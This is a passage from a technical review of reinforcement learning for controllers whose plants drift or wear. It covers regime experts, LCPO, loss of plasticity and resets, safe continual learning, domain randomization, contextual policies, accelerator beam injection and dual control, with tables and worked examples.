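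### Traffic without clear regimes

The experiments described so far switched between recorded traces at chosen moments. Hamadanian and colleagues also replayed two traces with their natural changes. One changed gradually over a day, while the other often jumped between quiet and busy periods.

On the smooth trace, a single A2C network could not keep up even though it learned continuously, because its exploration ended during moderate traffic and it never properly learned to handle light or heavy traffic. The experts' delays were lower by 22 per cent on average, and by up to a factor of two. On the trace with sudden jumps, the experts again did better, mainly during quiet periods, because the far larger delays in busy periods dominated the single network's training.

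The researchers also tested model-based change-point detection (MBCD), which needs no knowledge of web traffic. It fits models of the dynamics and starts a new model and policy when its existing models predict badly. With its default settings, it started hundreds of models. Even when tuned to start about as many models as there were experts, it did no better than the single A2C network on the smooth trace, and on the other trace it started new models at random. MBCD assumes that the dynamics are fairly predictable and that each regime lasts a minimum time, and this traffic met neither condition.

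The comparison favours the experts in two ways. MBCD trains its policies with soft actor-critic instead of A2C, so the learning algorithm could explain part of the gap. The experts' classifier was a statistical model fitted to the same trace it then classified, whereas an operator has to choose regimes before seeing future traffic.

A second application, video streaming, gave similar results. The policy chooses the picture quality of each four-second piece of video. Its reward is the quality, minus the change in quality from the previous piece, minus a penalty for any time the video stalls. The researchers switched among five simulated groups of users, whose connections differed in speed and steadiness. Experts nearly matched policies trained separately for each group and beat a standard hand-written rule, but a single network did not beat the rule.

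Here the safeguard let the policy choose only when the viewer's device had plenty of video in reserve, and the hand-written rule took over at other times. On its own, this would have given the policy no experience of low reserves, where mistakes cause stalls. The program therefore gave the policy a false reserve value, drawn at random between zero and the true value, so that it could train on low reserves while the real reserve was safe. This works because the reserve follows a simple equation, and few robots have dynamics that are so easy to simulate.

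### Holding old behaviour in place

Using a separate expert for each regime means assigning every moment to one regime, which is awkward when conditions vary continuously. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2024) introduces locally constrained policy optimization (LCPO), which constrains training instead of dividing conditions into regimes. LCPO needs only a measure of how much two conditions differ.

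At each update, the program collects new experience and searches a store of past experience for samples recorded under clearly different conditions. It then solves

minimise L(θ; new data), subject to D(θ₀, θ; old data) ≤ c,

where θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after the update, and L is the usual training loss. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the update changes the policy's probabilities for each action. The limit c is small. If the proposed step breaks the limit, the program halves it until it fits.

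In the two-weight example, the constraint would hold w₀ + w₁ at 1.1 while training raised w₀ to 2.2. w₁ would then have to be −1.1, the value that suits both conditions. The program uses the old samples only to keep the policy's outputs from changing. It does not train the policy to repeat the recorded actions, because some of those actions date from early training and were poor.

The researchers first illustrated LCPO on a three-by-three grid whose central trap is sometimes active. The shortest path crosses the centre, and the policy's inputs show whether the trap is active. After 12,000 rounds of training with an active trap, an A2C policy had forgotten the shortcut and took about 2,000 rounds to recover it, while LCPO recovered it almost at once.

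On five simulated control tasks with changing wind forces, LCPO did better overall than every other method that learned in service. It came close to "oracle" policies, which could train under all the conditions as often as needed before the test. The table shows tail delays in the web-request task, where lower is better. Any ± figure after an average gives its 95 per cent confidence range. Online elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier behaviour.

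| Method | Traffic 1 | Traffic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO, three settings | 1,048 to 1,076 | 586 to 617 |
| A2C | 1,716 ± 710 | 604 ± 109 |
| DQN | 1,701 ± 47 | 633 ± 7 |
| MBCD | 1,701 ± 112 | 678 ± 38 |
| Online EWC | 2,711 ± 232 | 724 ± 22 |
| Best oracle | 984 | 509 |

On the first traffic trace, LCPO's delays were at least 37 per cent lower than those of any other method that learned during deployment. On the second, A2C's average falls within the range of the three LCPO settings, so LCPO's advantage there is doubtful. The three settings differ in how far apart two conditions must be to count as different. The loosest setting admitted 26.7 times as many old samples as the strictest, with similar results. In the wind experiments, storing 500 of the 8 million or more samples was enough.

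LCPO requires measurements of the changing condition and assumes that the controller's actions do not affect that condition. Wind and web traffic can meet these requirements. Gearbox wear usually does not, because no sensor measures it directly and hard driving speeds it up.

### Why networks stop learning

Loss of plasticity has several possible causes. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. If training makes a unit's input negative for all the data, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero, so the unit is dormant and no longer contributes or learns. Weights also tend to grow during long training, which can make the loss much more sharply curved in some directions than in others and slow gradient descent. A network can also overfit to early data and then adjust poorly to later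 data. *SingularClip* (2026) lists further explanations, including "churn" (unintended changes in the network's outputs) and a loss of usable directions of curvature.

In an early large demonstration, *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on a repeating sequence of Atari games, with 20 million frames per visit to each game. In most games it learned more slowly on each return and eventually stopped improving. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, the weights changed only 20 per cent as much as on the first visit, although the training error was large. In a network that played only Alien for the same time, the weights still changed 75 per cent as much as at the start. In the network trained on the sequence, fewer than 1 per cent of the units in the affected layers still gave a nonzero output.

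Abbas and colleagues then replaced each unit with a pair that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so that one of the two is almost always active. The network kept its ability to learn but still had to relearn each game every time it came up again, which shows that preserving plasticity does not prevent forgetting.

Switching from one game to another is a far larger change than most wear causes. Switching between modes of the same game is a closer comparison. In those tests, the loss of plasticity was clear in Breakout, absent in Freeway, and limited to one mode in Space Invaders.

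### The walker on changing ground

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in a control task. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common on-policy method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction of the floor to a value drawn from 0.02 to 2.00 on a logarithmic scale, so half the values were below 0.2.

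Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO learned to walk well at the initial friction, then did progressively worse as the friction changed. Even at constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. A machine that takes 50 control steps a second would reach 20 million steps in less than five days. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the network lost a good policy and then could not relearn it.

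Part of the problem came from Adam, the optimizer that sets the size of each weight change. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With standard settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000. A sudden large gradient therefore raises the numerator much faster than the denominator, which causes a very large step. Making both averages cover about 100 updates helped considerably, but performance still declined over successive changes in friction.

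Strong L2 regularization, which pulls all weights towards zero, prevented the decline but also kept the ant from finding better ways to walk. Combining L2 regularization one tenth as strong with continual backpropagation worked best. Continual backpropagation scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. It regularly gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not affect the network's output at first. New units are exempt from replacement for a time. In the ant's network, this replaced about one unit per layer every 39 updates, and the ant kept adapting with little or no decline.

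Tests with abrupt jumps in friction may overstate the loss of plasticity in machines that wear slowly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier research concentrated on abrupt changes and shows, in theory and experiments, that networks can keep their plasticity when change is gradual. However, Dohare and colleagues also tested a small prediction problem in which one input at a time changed at intervals, and networks with six common types of unit all lost plasticity. The ant's performance also collapsed at constant friction, so an operator cannot rely on slow wear alone to prevent loss of plasticity.

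### Exploration noise, resets and regularization

Recent work connects loss of plasticity to the shrinking exploration of a converged policy. For continuous commands, PPO usually explores by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which often becomes very small during training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the average gradient size grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the sharpest curvature of the loss at least as fast as 1/σ². Gradient descent becomes unstable when its step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 makes the largest stable step about 100 times smaller.

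A policy with little noise is hard to retrain because it tries few new commands and its usual learning rate may be too large. Grieco and colleagues suggest making the learning rate proportional to σ². Their experiments, which include a real seven-jointed arm, also link σ to loss of plasticity, and they conclude that several existing remedies work partly by changing σ. The theory covers only PPO with this kind of noise, so it does not explain the results with Rainbow, which chooses among discrete actions.

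Resetting units can itself cause instability. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) moves each unit only part of the way towards a new random state. Like the soft resets of Iten and colleagues, it blends incoming weights with new random values, but the fraction replaced varies by unit, and outgoing weights shrink by the same fraction. The fraction depends on the unit's usefulness, measured by the size of its gradients. Units with gradients at or below their layer's average get the largest fraction, while a unit 20 per cent above average gets only about 8 per cent of that maximum.

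A test of partial resets ran for 400 million steps on another version of the ant, with new friction every 20 million steps. A collapse was defined as a drop in return of at least 8,000 that lasted for 4 million steps. Partial resets had no collapses in 15 runs, and every other method had some. The count depends on the threshold, but partial resets also had no collapses with a threshold of 4,000, while plain Adam and every method that replaces whole units collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs.

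Continual backpropagation was among the methods that collapsed, even though it kept the share of dormant units almost constant. Preventing dormant units is therefore not enough to keep training stable. On a sequence of robot-arm tasks, whole-unit resets had higher average scores over the whole sequence than plain Adam (about 0.20 versus 0.147) but lower final scores (0.100 to 0.155 versus 0.167). Partial resets scored highest on both measures, with 0.231 and 0.200. These tasks changed the arm's goals, and each score comes from only five runs.

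A learner with a large replay buffer can reset its whole network and retrain it from stored data, whereas an on-policy learner, which keeps no such data, would have to start again on the live machine. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied periodic resets on a simulated quadruped and humanoid with noisy sensors, where early corrupted data dominate the buffer. Plasticity fell after each reset, but by less each time, until the fall was negligible. With layer normalization, which rescales the outputs within each layer, plasticity continued to fall after every reset. The shrinking loss without layer normalization favours frequent resets early in training and fewer later. The robots themselves did not change, so the experiment does not show how often to reset after drift.

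A reset can restore plasticity without erasing old skills if it keeps the weights those skills use. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Robot Locomotion* does this after each task by giving new random values only to the unoccupied weights. The number of free weights limits how many skills one network can hold.

### Staying within safety limits while relearning

Relearning is most dangerous just after a change, when the policy is at its worst. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a simulated cheetah that lost or regained its front or back leg every million steps. The cheetah was rewarded for running forwards but was supposed to stay below 3.2 metres per second.

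One of their methods, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. It also uses EWC, which adds this penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of an earlier condition, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the EWC penalty. The table compares Safe EWC with PPO, PPO plus EWC, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected safety cost at each update. Forgetting is the reward lost between visits to a condition, as a fraction of the reward gained by learning.

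| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

CPO reduced violations but forgot far more than PPO, and EWC alone did not reduce forgetting. Safe EWC did best on both forgetting and safety. Its reward was lower than PPO's, which is partly unavoidable because PPO earned some of its reward by breaking the speed limit.

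The conflict was sharper for a robot arm that had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. CPO's violations jumped when the task switched to the button, although the mug rule had not changed, and jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. Coursey and colleagues conclude that no existing method combines good performance, memory and safety. They told the algorithms when each change happened and required them to meet the limits only on average, so the problem is harder for a machine that must never break its limits.

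If an operator can predict a change, the controller can become more cautious before it arrives. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) divides the predicted change in conditions by the number of steps until it happens, then divides this rate by the fastest one the controller has recently handled safely. If the ratio is above 1, the safety limits tighten. For example, a predicted change of 0.6 over 20 steps is 0.03 per step. If the fastest rate recently handled safely is 0.02, the ratio is 1.5.

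In a simulated task of merging into motorway traffic, the complete method, which also rations permitted violations, led to fewer violations than fixed limits did and earned a competitive reward. The program read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator and could forecast them from past patterns, but it would not be able to forecast a part breaking without warning.

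## Training across a known range of plants

Retraining starts only after the plant has changed, and performance suffers while the network learns. Designers can instead train the policy in advance for the changes they expect. This is easy in a simulator, which can use a new motor strength or payload for every training episode. The policy's weights can then stay fixed in service.

### Contexts and how a policy can use them

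Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave this idea its standard form. A contextual Markov decision process has a set of contexts C and a function M that assigns a complete decision process to each context c:

M(c) = (S, A, pᶜ, rᶜ, π₀ᶜ).

The states S and actions A are the same in every context, but the transition rule pᶜ, the reward rᶜ and the distribution of starting states π₀ᶜ can differ. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t) from earlier sections, the context is the actuator strength b, and changing b changes the transition rule but not the reward.

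The context stays fixed throughout an episode. Hallak and colleagues argue against treating it as one more state variable, because the enlarged process would split into separate pieces with no transitions between them. The definition fits slow wear well, since a gearbox barely changes during one episode, but it doesn't fit a motor that overheats partway through a task.

If a sensor or a maintenance record supplies the context, the policy can receive it as an input, along with the state. Domain randomization leaves it out. The program draws a context at random for each episode and trains one policy to maximise the average return over all the draws, so the same command rule has to serve every version of the plant. Robust training in the strict sense maximises the return in the worst context instead of the average. (A policy can also estimate the context from recent movements, as the next section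 explains.)

Training across a range of plants works if the designer knows which parameters will drift, the training range includes the values that will occur, the simulator is accurate once those parameters are set correctly, and one network can control every plant in the range.

### What one policy gives up

Even a perfect network performs worse when it must control several plants without knowing which one it is controlling. Let the policy be u = −kx with unlimited commands, so each step multiplies the error by 1.1 − bk. The ideal gain is still 1.1/b, which gives a summed squared error of 1 when starting from x = 1.

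If b can be 1 or 0.5, the ideal gains are 1.1 and 2.2 respectively. A single gain of 1.47 minimises the worst-case cost, giving factors of −0.37 and 0.37 and a cost of 1.16 on both plants. Domain randomization minimises the average cost instead, which gives a gain of about 1.36 and costs of 1.07 and 1.21. With either compromise, both plants do worse than with their own ideal gain.

The performance penalty rises steeply as the range widens. The table shows the best worst-case gain for several ranges of actuator strength, each given as the ratio of the strongest to the weakest.

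| Strongest ÷ weakest | Size of error factor at either end | Cost at either end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5.26 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 105 |
| 21 | 1 | unbounded |

A designer who doubles the range as a precaution may therefore pay little or a great deal, depending on how wide it already was.

No single gain works if the control direction can reverse, because the plant is stable for k between 0.1 and 2.1 when b = 1, but between −2.1 and −0.1 when b = −1. With a nonlinear rule, the next states of the two plants still average 1.1x whatever the command at x, so at least one plant moves further from the target.

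Letting the policy observe the context removes the conflict, because u = −1.1x/b works for every plant whose b is not zero. But the measurement has to be roughly right. If the policy uses a wrong value b̂, the error is multiplied by 1.1(1 − b/b̂) at each step. An actuator at half its recorded strength gives a factor of 0.55, so the error still shrinks. If b̂ has the right magnitude but the wrong sign, the factor is 2.2 and the error more than doubles.

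The ideal rule multiplies the state by a number that depends on the context, b. A network that receives b as an extra input has to approximate this product. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates some of another network's weights, so the context can change how the policy responds to the state.

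Benad and colleagues built a set of simulated tasks called the Actuator Inversion Benchmark. They call a task's contexts overlapping if one policy can do well in all of them without being told the context, as with many changes in mass or gravity. The contexts are non-overlapping if every policy that has no memory and isn't told the context loses substantial return in at least one of them. Reversed actuators and swapped control channels usually produce non-overlapping contexts.

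The researchers' method, which estimates the context, beat domain randomization by an average of 58.1 per cent on contexts held out from training, and beat a policy given the true context as an extra input by 11.5 per cent. Most of the gap with domain randomization therefore seems to come from having the context, and a smaller part from how the network uses it. The researchers chose many of the tasks because no single policy works well across their contexts, so 58.1 per cent would be a poor estimate of the gap under ordinary wear.

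### Temporary caution

A robust policy remains cautious even when the plant has been stable for months. In the first version of BAPR, the method mentioned earlier for reversed actuators, Zhang and colleagues tried to make caution temporary. Their program trains ten critics and, apart from a bonus for randomness, rates each command by

average estimate + β × spread.

The spread is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. Because β is negative, training steers the policy away from commands for which these estimates differ widely.

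After each round of training, the program computes a surprise score from unusual rewards, disagreement among the critics and changes in their weights. A Bayesian change-point detector converts this score into λ, which is close to zero in stable periods and rises after a surprise. The program then replaces β with β − cλ, where c is a constant, so the policy is more cautious when λ is higher.

The BAPR experiments used simulated robots that switched among four combinations of properties such as gravity, mass and joint damping. Each combination lasted 60 training rounds on average. The table shows average returns and standard deviations across runs, with five runs of BAPR on HalfCheetah and three on the ant. ESCP is an earlier method that gives the policy a learned description of the context.

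| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 15,682 ± 4,785 | 17,171 ± 194 |
| ESCP | 17,297 ± 3,356 | 4,600 ± 4,406 |
| BAPR | 17,862 ± 3,327 | 20,679 ± 3,402 |

Soft actor-critic received no context and learned one policy from the mixture, much as in domain randomization. On the ant it earned 83 per cent of BAPR's return, a gap about as large as the spread between BAPR's runs. No method learned a useful policy on the walker or the hopper, two robots that are harder to balance, even when gravity varied by only 5 per cent.

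Temporary caution contributed little to BAPR's score. Switching it off lowered the return on HalfCheetah by 9 per cent, well within the spread between runs. Removing the network that describes the context lowered the return by 47 per cent, and that network had learned from the simulator's labels for each condition.

The caution probably mattered so little because β barely changed in the main experiments. The researchers report a β of about −3 when c is 2 and λ is 0.5, which implies a normal value of −2. The main experiments used a c of 0.5, and λ rarely exceeded 0.4, so β moved only from −2 to about −2.2. A larger c made the policy too cautious and delayed its recovery.

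The detector was also unreliable. In one run on the ant, it missed 9 of 22 switches and took a median of 13 training rounds to detect the others, about a fifth of a typical condition's duration. And because β enters only the training loss, adjusting it after a detected switch cannot make a frozen policy more cautious.

### Choosing the parameters and the range

A designer has to decide which parameters to vary, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten values for each of five parameters make 100,000 combinations. A fault the designer left out, such as a bent tool, may resemble none of them. A parameter may also be easy to vary in simulation but impossible to measure in service. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples that differ in how well a robot can observe them: it may be able to identify a broken leg, it can measure the friction of a floor only with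 noise, and it may be unable to observe the mass of an external object.

Before the CARL benchmark, researchers often tested generalization by altering standard tasks by hand, for instance by lengthening the pole in a balancing task, but the lengths differed between publications. CARL makes this context explicit by exposing the physical parameters of existing tasks as settings with defined ranges, and lets the experimenter choose whether the policy receives them. Of its 131 parameters, 98 per cent affect the dynamics.

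In their first tests, Benjamins and colleagues trained DDPG to swing up a pendulum while varying one parameter at a time, drawing its values from a normal distribution around the default. A standard deviation of 10 per cent of the default barely affected training, but 50 per cent could make the task hard. At 50 per cent, giving the policy the parameter's current value generally helped, most clearly for gravity and for the pendulum's length and mass.

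A second test examined performance outside the training range. The simulated lunar lander trained on 100 gravity values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.7 metres per second squared (the gravity of Mars) and a standard deviation of 1.45. The central 95 per cent of the distribution runs from about 0.9 to 6.5, which includes the Moon and Mars but excludes Pluto, Earth, Neptune and Jupiter. Within this range, landers that received the gravity value earned more reward and crashed less often than those that did not.

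Outside the training range, performance depended on whether gravity was weaker or stronger. The lander crashed least often on Pluto, where weak gravity leaves more time to land, although it probably wasted fuel preparing for a harder descent. It sometimes landed on Earth and Neptune, but crashes became more frequent as gravity increased. The edge of the training range is therefore a poor guide to where a policy will fail. The effect of a change also depends on which parameter changes, since a weaker motor, unlike weaker gravity, would usually make the task harder.

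Newer tests score interpolation (new values inside the training range) separately from extrapolation (values beyond it). For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) reports interpolation scores of 0.94 to 0.97 on a simulated walker.

When the tested range of actuator strengths widened from 0.5–1.5 to extremes of 0.1 and 2.0, scores fell to between 0.70 and 0.78. The best method scored 0.781, only 4 per cent more than a domain-randomized controller. On a harder task, catching a ball in a cup, the best extrapolation score was 0.372, and two controllers that received the true context scored 0.227 and 0.278. The correct context value is of limited use to a network that has not learned how to respond to similar values. The scores do not show how much of the loss is regret.

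Saxena and colleagues point out that contextual methods still need retraining for any context missing from the training set. Wear that continues indefinitely will eventually take a plant outside any fixed training range. If the range extends down to half strength, an actuator that loses 1 per cent of its remaining strength each month will leave it after 69 months, and the operator will then need another remedy, such as an adaptive fallback controller.

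Most contextual training holds the context fixed within each episode, so it also leaves out changes that happen during an episode. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) tested schedules that change the context partway through training episodes. These schedules improved generalization even though the policies did not visit a wider range of states, so broader state coverage cannot explain the benefit.

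### One network or several

A network that receives the correct context may still fail to learn the whole range. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared three approaches in simulated control tasks: one universal policy that received the context, a separate policy for each of 100 contexts, and sets of 15 policies. One parameter varied from 0.1 to 10 times its default value. The table shows scores averaged over all 100 contexts, where higher is better.

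| Task and parameter | Universal policy | 100 separate policies | 15 at random | 15 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole length | 0.544 | 0.911 | 0.950 | 0.972 |
| Pendulum, mass | 0.579 | 0.624 | 0.665 | 0.693 |
| Two-legged walker, friction | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.724 | 0.669 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
| Average of 12 tests | 0.696 | 0.809 | 0.890 | 0.900 |

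The universal policy had the lowest average score. But the 100 separate policies did worse than sets of 15, which would be impossible if training always found the best policy for its context. Training often failed, and when it did, a policy trained for a neighbouring context did better than the context's own policy. The universal policy's low scores may also be due to unreliable training, so they do not prove that one network is too small for the range. The range, a factor of 100, is much wider than most wear would produce.

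Cho and colleagues choose the 15 contexts one at a time, training a policy in each before choosing the next. They use a Gaussian process to predict how well a policy trained in each context x would perform there, and they assume that its performance drops by θ|x − x′| when it is used in context x′, where θ is a constant. They then train the next policy in the context where these estimates predict the largest improvement over the policies already trained.

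If training worked equally well everywhere, K evenly spaced policies covering a range of width L would have an average loss of θL/(4K), so 15 policies would lose a fifteenth as much as a single policy trained at the middle of the range. Real losses are less regular. In the earlier worked example, the cost rose slowly as the actuator weakened, then sharply near the stability limit. The researchers acknowledge that their linear model of the loss is an approximation.

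Choosing contexts carefully added little in these tests, since 15 random contexts scored 0.890 on average and 15 chosen ones scored 0.900. Most of the gain came from having several policies to choose from. The scores also use the best policy for each context, and on a working machine the operator would have to know the current context to choose that policy. The method handles only one varying parameter, so it does not solve the problem of 100,000 combinations.

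### From simulation to a real accelerator

Domain randomization can also compensate for an imperfect simulator. If the designer is unsure of a magnet's strength, training can cover a range of strengths, and the real machine may then behave like one of the simulated ones. This fails if the simulator omits an effect that no choice of parameters can reproduce.

Awal, Hetzel and colleagues (2025), in *Injection optimization at particle accelerators via reinforcement learning*, tested the approach at the Cooler Synchrotron (COSY) in Jülich, Germany. A 94-metre beam line carries ions from a smaller accelerator, a cyclotron, to the synchrotron's storage ring. Drift in the cyclotron's magnetic field changes the incoming beam, and operators compensate by adjusting magnets by hand. The policy controlled four focusing and seven steering magnets in the last section of the line to give the beam a requested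 position and width on a screen at the injection point.

The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation with soft actor-critic. For each episode, the program drew new values for

- the shape, angle and offset of the incoming beam, and the number of clusters of particles in it;
- the strength of the magnets and their initial settings;
- an offset in the magnet readings.

These values stayed fixed for the episode's 32 steps, while random noise disturbed the observations at every step. The critic received the true values, which is possible because only training uses the critic. Instead of the true values, the policy received the current magnet settings and beam measurements, the target, and the last seven sets of settings and measurements.

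On the real machine, the policy had 16 steps for each task. Its average error was 0.19 millimetres for the beam's position and 0.7 millimetres for its width, and none of the incoming beam was lost. The position result is strong. The requested widths were only 2 to 5 millimetres, so the width error was 14 to 35 per cent of the target, although the width readings were noisy.

Awal and colleagues also compared the policy with a human operator on tasks that used only the steering magnets. Both reached similar accuracy, but the policy took about 17 minutes and the operator about an hour. The comparison covers only the beam's position, so it does not show that the policy matches an operator at setting the beam's width. The study also left out the beam's angle, which matters for injection but which the sensors could not measure.

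To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers trained more policies, each missing one part, and compared their position errors on five steering tasks. Removing domain randomization increased the error most. Removing the observation noise had a smaller effect. The result supports varying the simulator, but the researchers did not compare wider and narrower ranges of variation or deliberately change the machine during a task.

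*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, describes a similar transfer at another accelerator, ARES. Three policies trained for millions of steps in simulation ran on the real machine without further training. Their median beam error was smaller than Nelder–Mead's, a standard search method, but Nelder–Mead had fewer steps because beam time was limited.

The COSY policy also received recent history, so its success cannot be attributed to domain randomization alone. Removing that history noticeably increased its error. In a typical run, the policy made exploratory changes to the magnets and then settled on a setting, which suggests that it used the beam's responses to identify which version of the plant it was controlling.

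## Inferring hidden changes from recent history

A controller can infer the hidden properties of many plants, like the beam line at COSY, from how they respond to commands. If a joint moves less than usual after the same command, it has probably weakened, even if no sensor measures its strength. A policy that receives recent states and commands can use this evidence to change its behaviour within seconds, without any change to its weights.

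### The belief about a hidden context

When the context drifts and the controller cannot observe it, the sensor readings are no longer a complete state. A new joint and a worn one can have the same angle and speed but respond differently to the same command, so the current readings alone do not determine the probabilities of the next readings. The complete state is the pair (s, c), where s is what the sensors measure and c is the context.

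A problem of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has the states, actions, transition rule, reward and discount factor of an ordinary decision process, plus a set of observations and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Here the observation is s. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, note that every decision process with changing dynamics is a special case of a POMDP.

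The best policy for a POMDP acts on a belief, which is the probability of each possible context given everything observed so far. Suppose action a takes the plant from s to s′. The new belief is

b′(c) = b(c)·p(s′ | s, a, c) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the context can change between steps, a second calculation allows for that: b″(c′) = Σ p(c′ | c)·b′(c), summed over all contexts c.

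For example, suppose a plant follows x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t), plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. The actuator strength b is either 1 or 0.5, and the initial probability of half strength is 1 per cent. At x = 1, a command of −1 should move the plant to 0.1 at full strength or 0.6 at half strength. If it moves to 0.5, that reading is about 1,800 times as likely at half strength as at full strength, and the probability of half strength rises to 95 per cent. If the plant is instead at x = 0.1, a command of −0.1 should move it to 0.01 or 0.06. A reading of 0.05 is only 1.08 times as likely at half strength, so the probability stays close to 1 per cent.

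A policy that receives both s and the belief is again acting in an ordinary decision process, because the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. Maximising the return in this process also determines how much to experiment, since a command that makes the belief more certain can raise later rewards. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. In the previous section's example, it would need a separate probability for each of the 100,000 parameter combinations. Practical methods therefore train a network to extract the relevant information from recent history.

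Remembering one past state can let a single linear controller stabilise plants that would otherwise need different controllers. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider the plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. The rule u(t) = kx(t) multiplies x by a + k at each step, and no k keeps this factor between −1 and 1 for both plants. But the rule u(t) = −0.21x(t−1) stabilises both. If a is 1.1, x tends to keep its sign from step to step, and if a is −1.1, the sign tends to alternate. In both cases x(t−1) tends to have the same sign as a·x(t), so the command counteracts that term, and the size of x eventually shrinks by about 15 per cent a step.

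### Why good control makes identification harder

The earlier example with x = 0.1 points to a general difficulty in estimating b from small commands. Subtracting 1.1x(t) from the next state leaves b·u(t) plus noise, so a program can estimate b by least squares. The standard error is 0.1/√(Σu²), summed over the recorded commands. After ten steps, it is 0.32 for commands of about 0.1 in size and 0.03 for commands of about 1. The table also gives the number of steps before a loss of strength equals two standard errors.

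| Size of commands | Standard error after 10 steps | Steps to detect a 50% loss | Steps to detect a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 16 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 4 |

Good control keeps commands small, which makes a change in the plant slower to detect. At full strength, the trained policy u = −0.9x holds x to a standard deviation of 0.10, so its commands have a standard deviation of 0.09. Larger commands would reveal a change sooner, but they disturb the plant. Adding a random push of +0.1 or −0.1 at every step makes each step about three times as informative and doubles the mean squared distance from the target. Pushes of +1 or −1 make each step about 220 times as informative as it is without pushes, but the mean squared distance is 101 times as large. Control engineers call the problem of balancing these effects dual control. Fujinami and colleagues note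 that it is generally intractable when the policy can be any function of its history, and they restrict themselves to linear rules with a short memory.

This calculation assumes that the growth factor of 1.1 is known. If it is not, and the command is always −0.9x, the data determine only the combined factor a − 0.9b. An actuator at half strength with a = 1.1 gives a combined factor of 0.65, and so does one at full strength with a = 1.55. The ideal gains are 2.2 and 1.55 respectively, but no amount of data from this policy can distinguish the two cases. Changing the gain or adding a few random pushes to the command would distinguish them.

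*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of varied commands on a simulated two-legged robot. The team fitted a dynamics model to 40,000 recorded steps and retrained a policy inside it. When all the steps came from one policy, the retrained policy had a normalised return of 0.15. With the same amount of data, the return rose to 0.42 when the steps came from 50 policies and to 0.90 when they came from 320. The model fitted to one policy's data could predict stable walking for a policy that fell at once.

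Sometimes the current state already contains most of the evidence about a hidden change. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) simulated a walker in a small room with a hidden wind that pushes it towards one side. They measured how much information, in nats, knowing the wind would add about the walker's next position. The figure was 0.87 when averaged evenly over the room and 0.62 at the positions the walker visited, partly because a wall blocks the drift. It fell to 0.08 after allowing for what each position already reveals about the wind, since a walker against the left wall has probably had a wind from the right. Moving the walker to a random position every two steps raised this last figure to 0.72.

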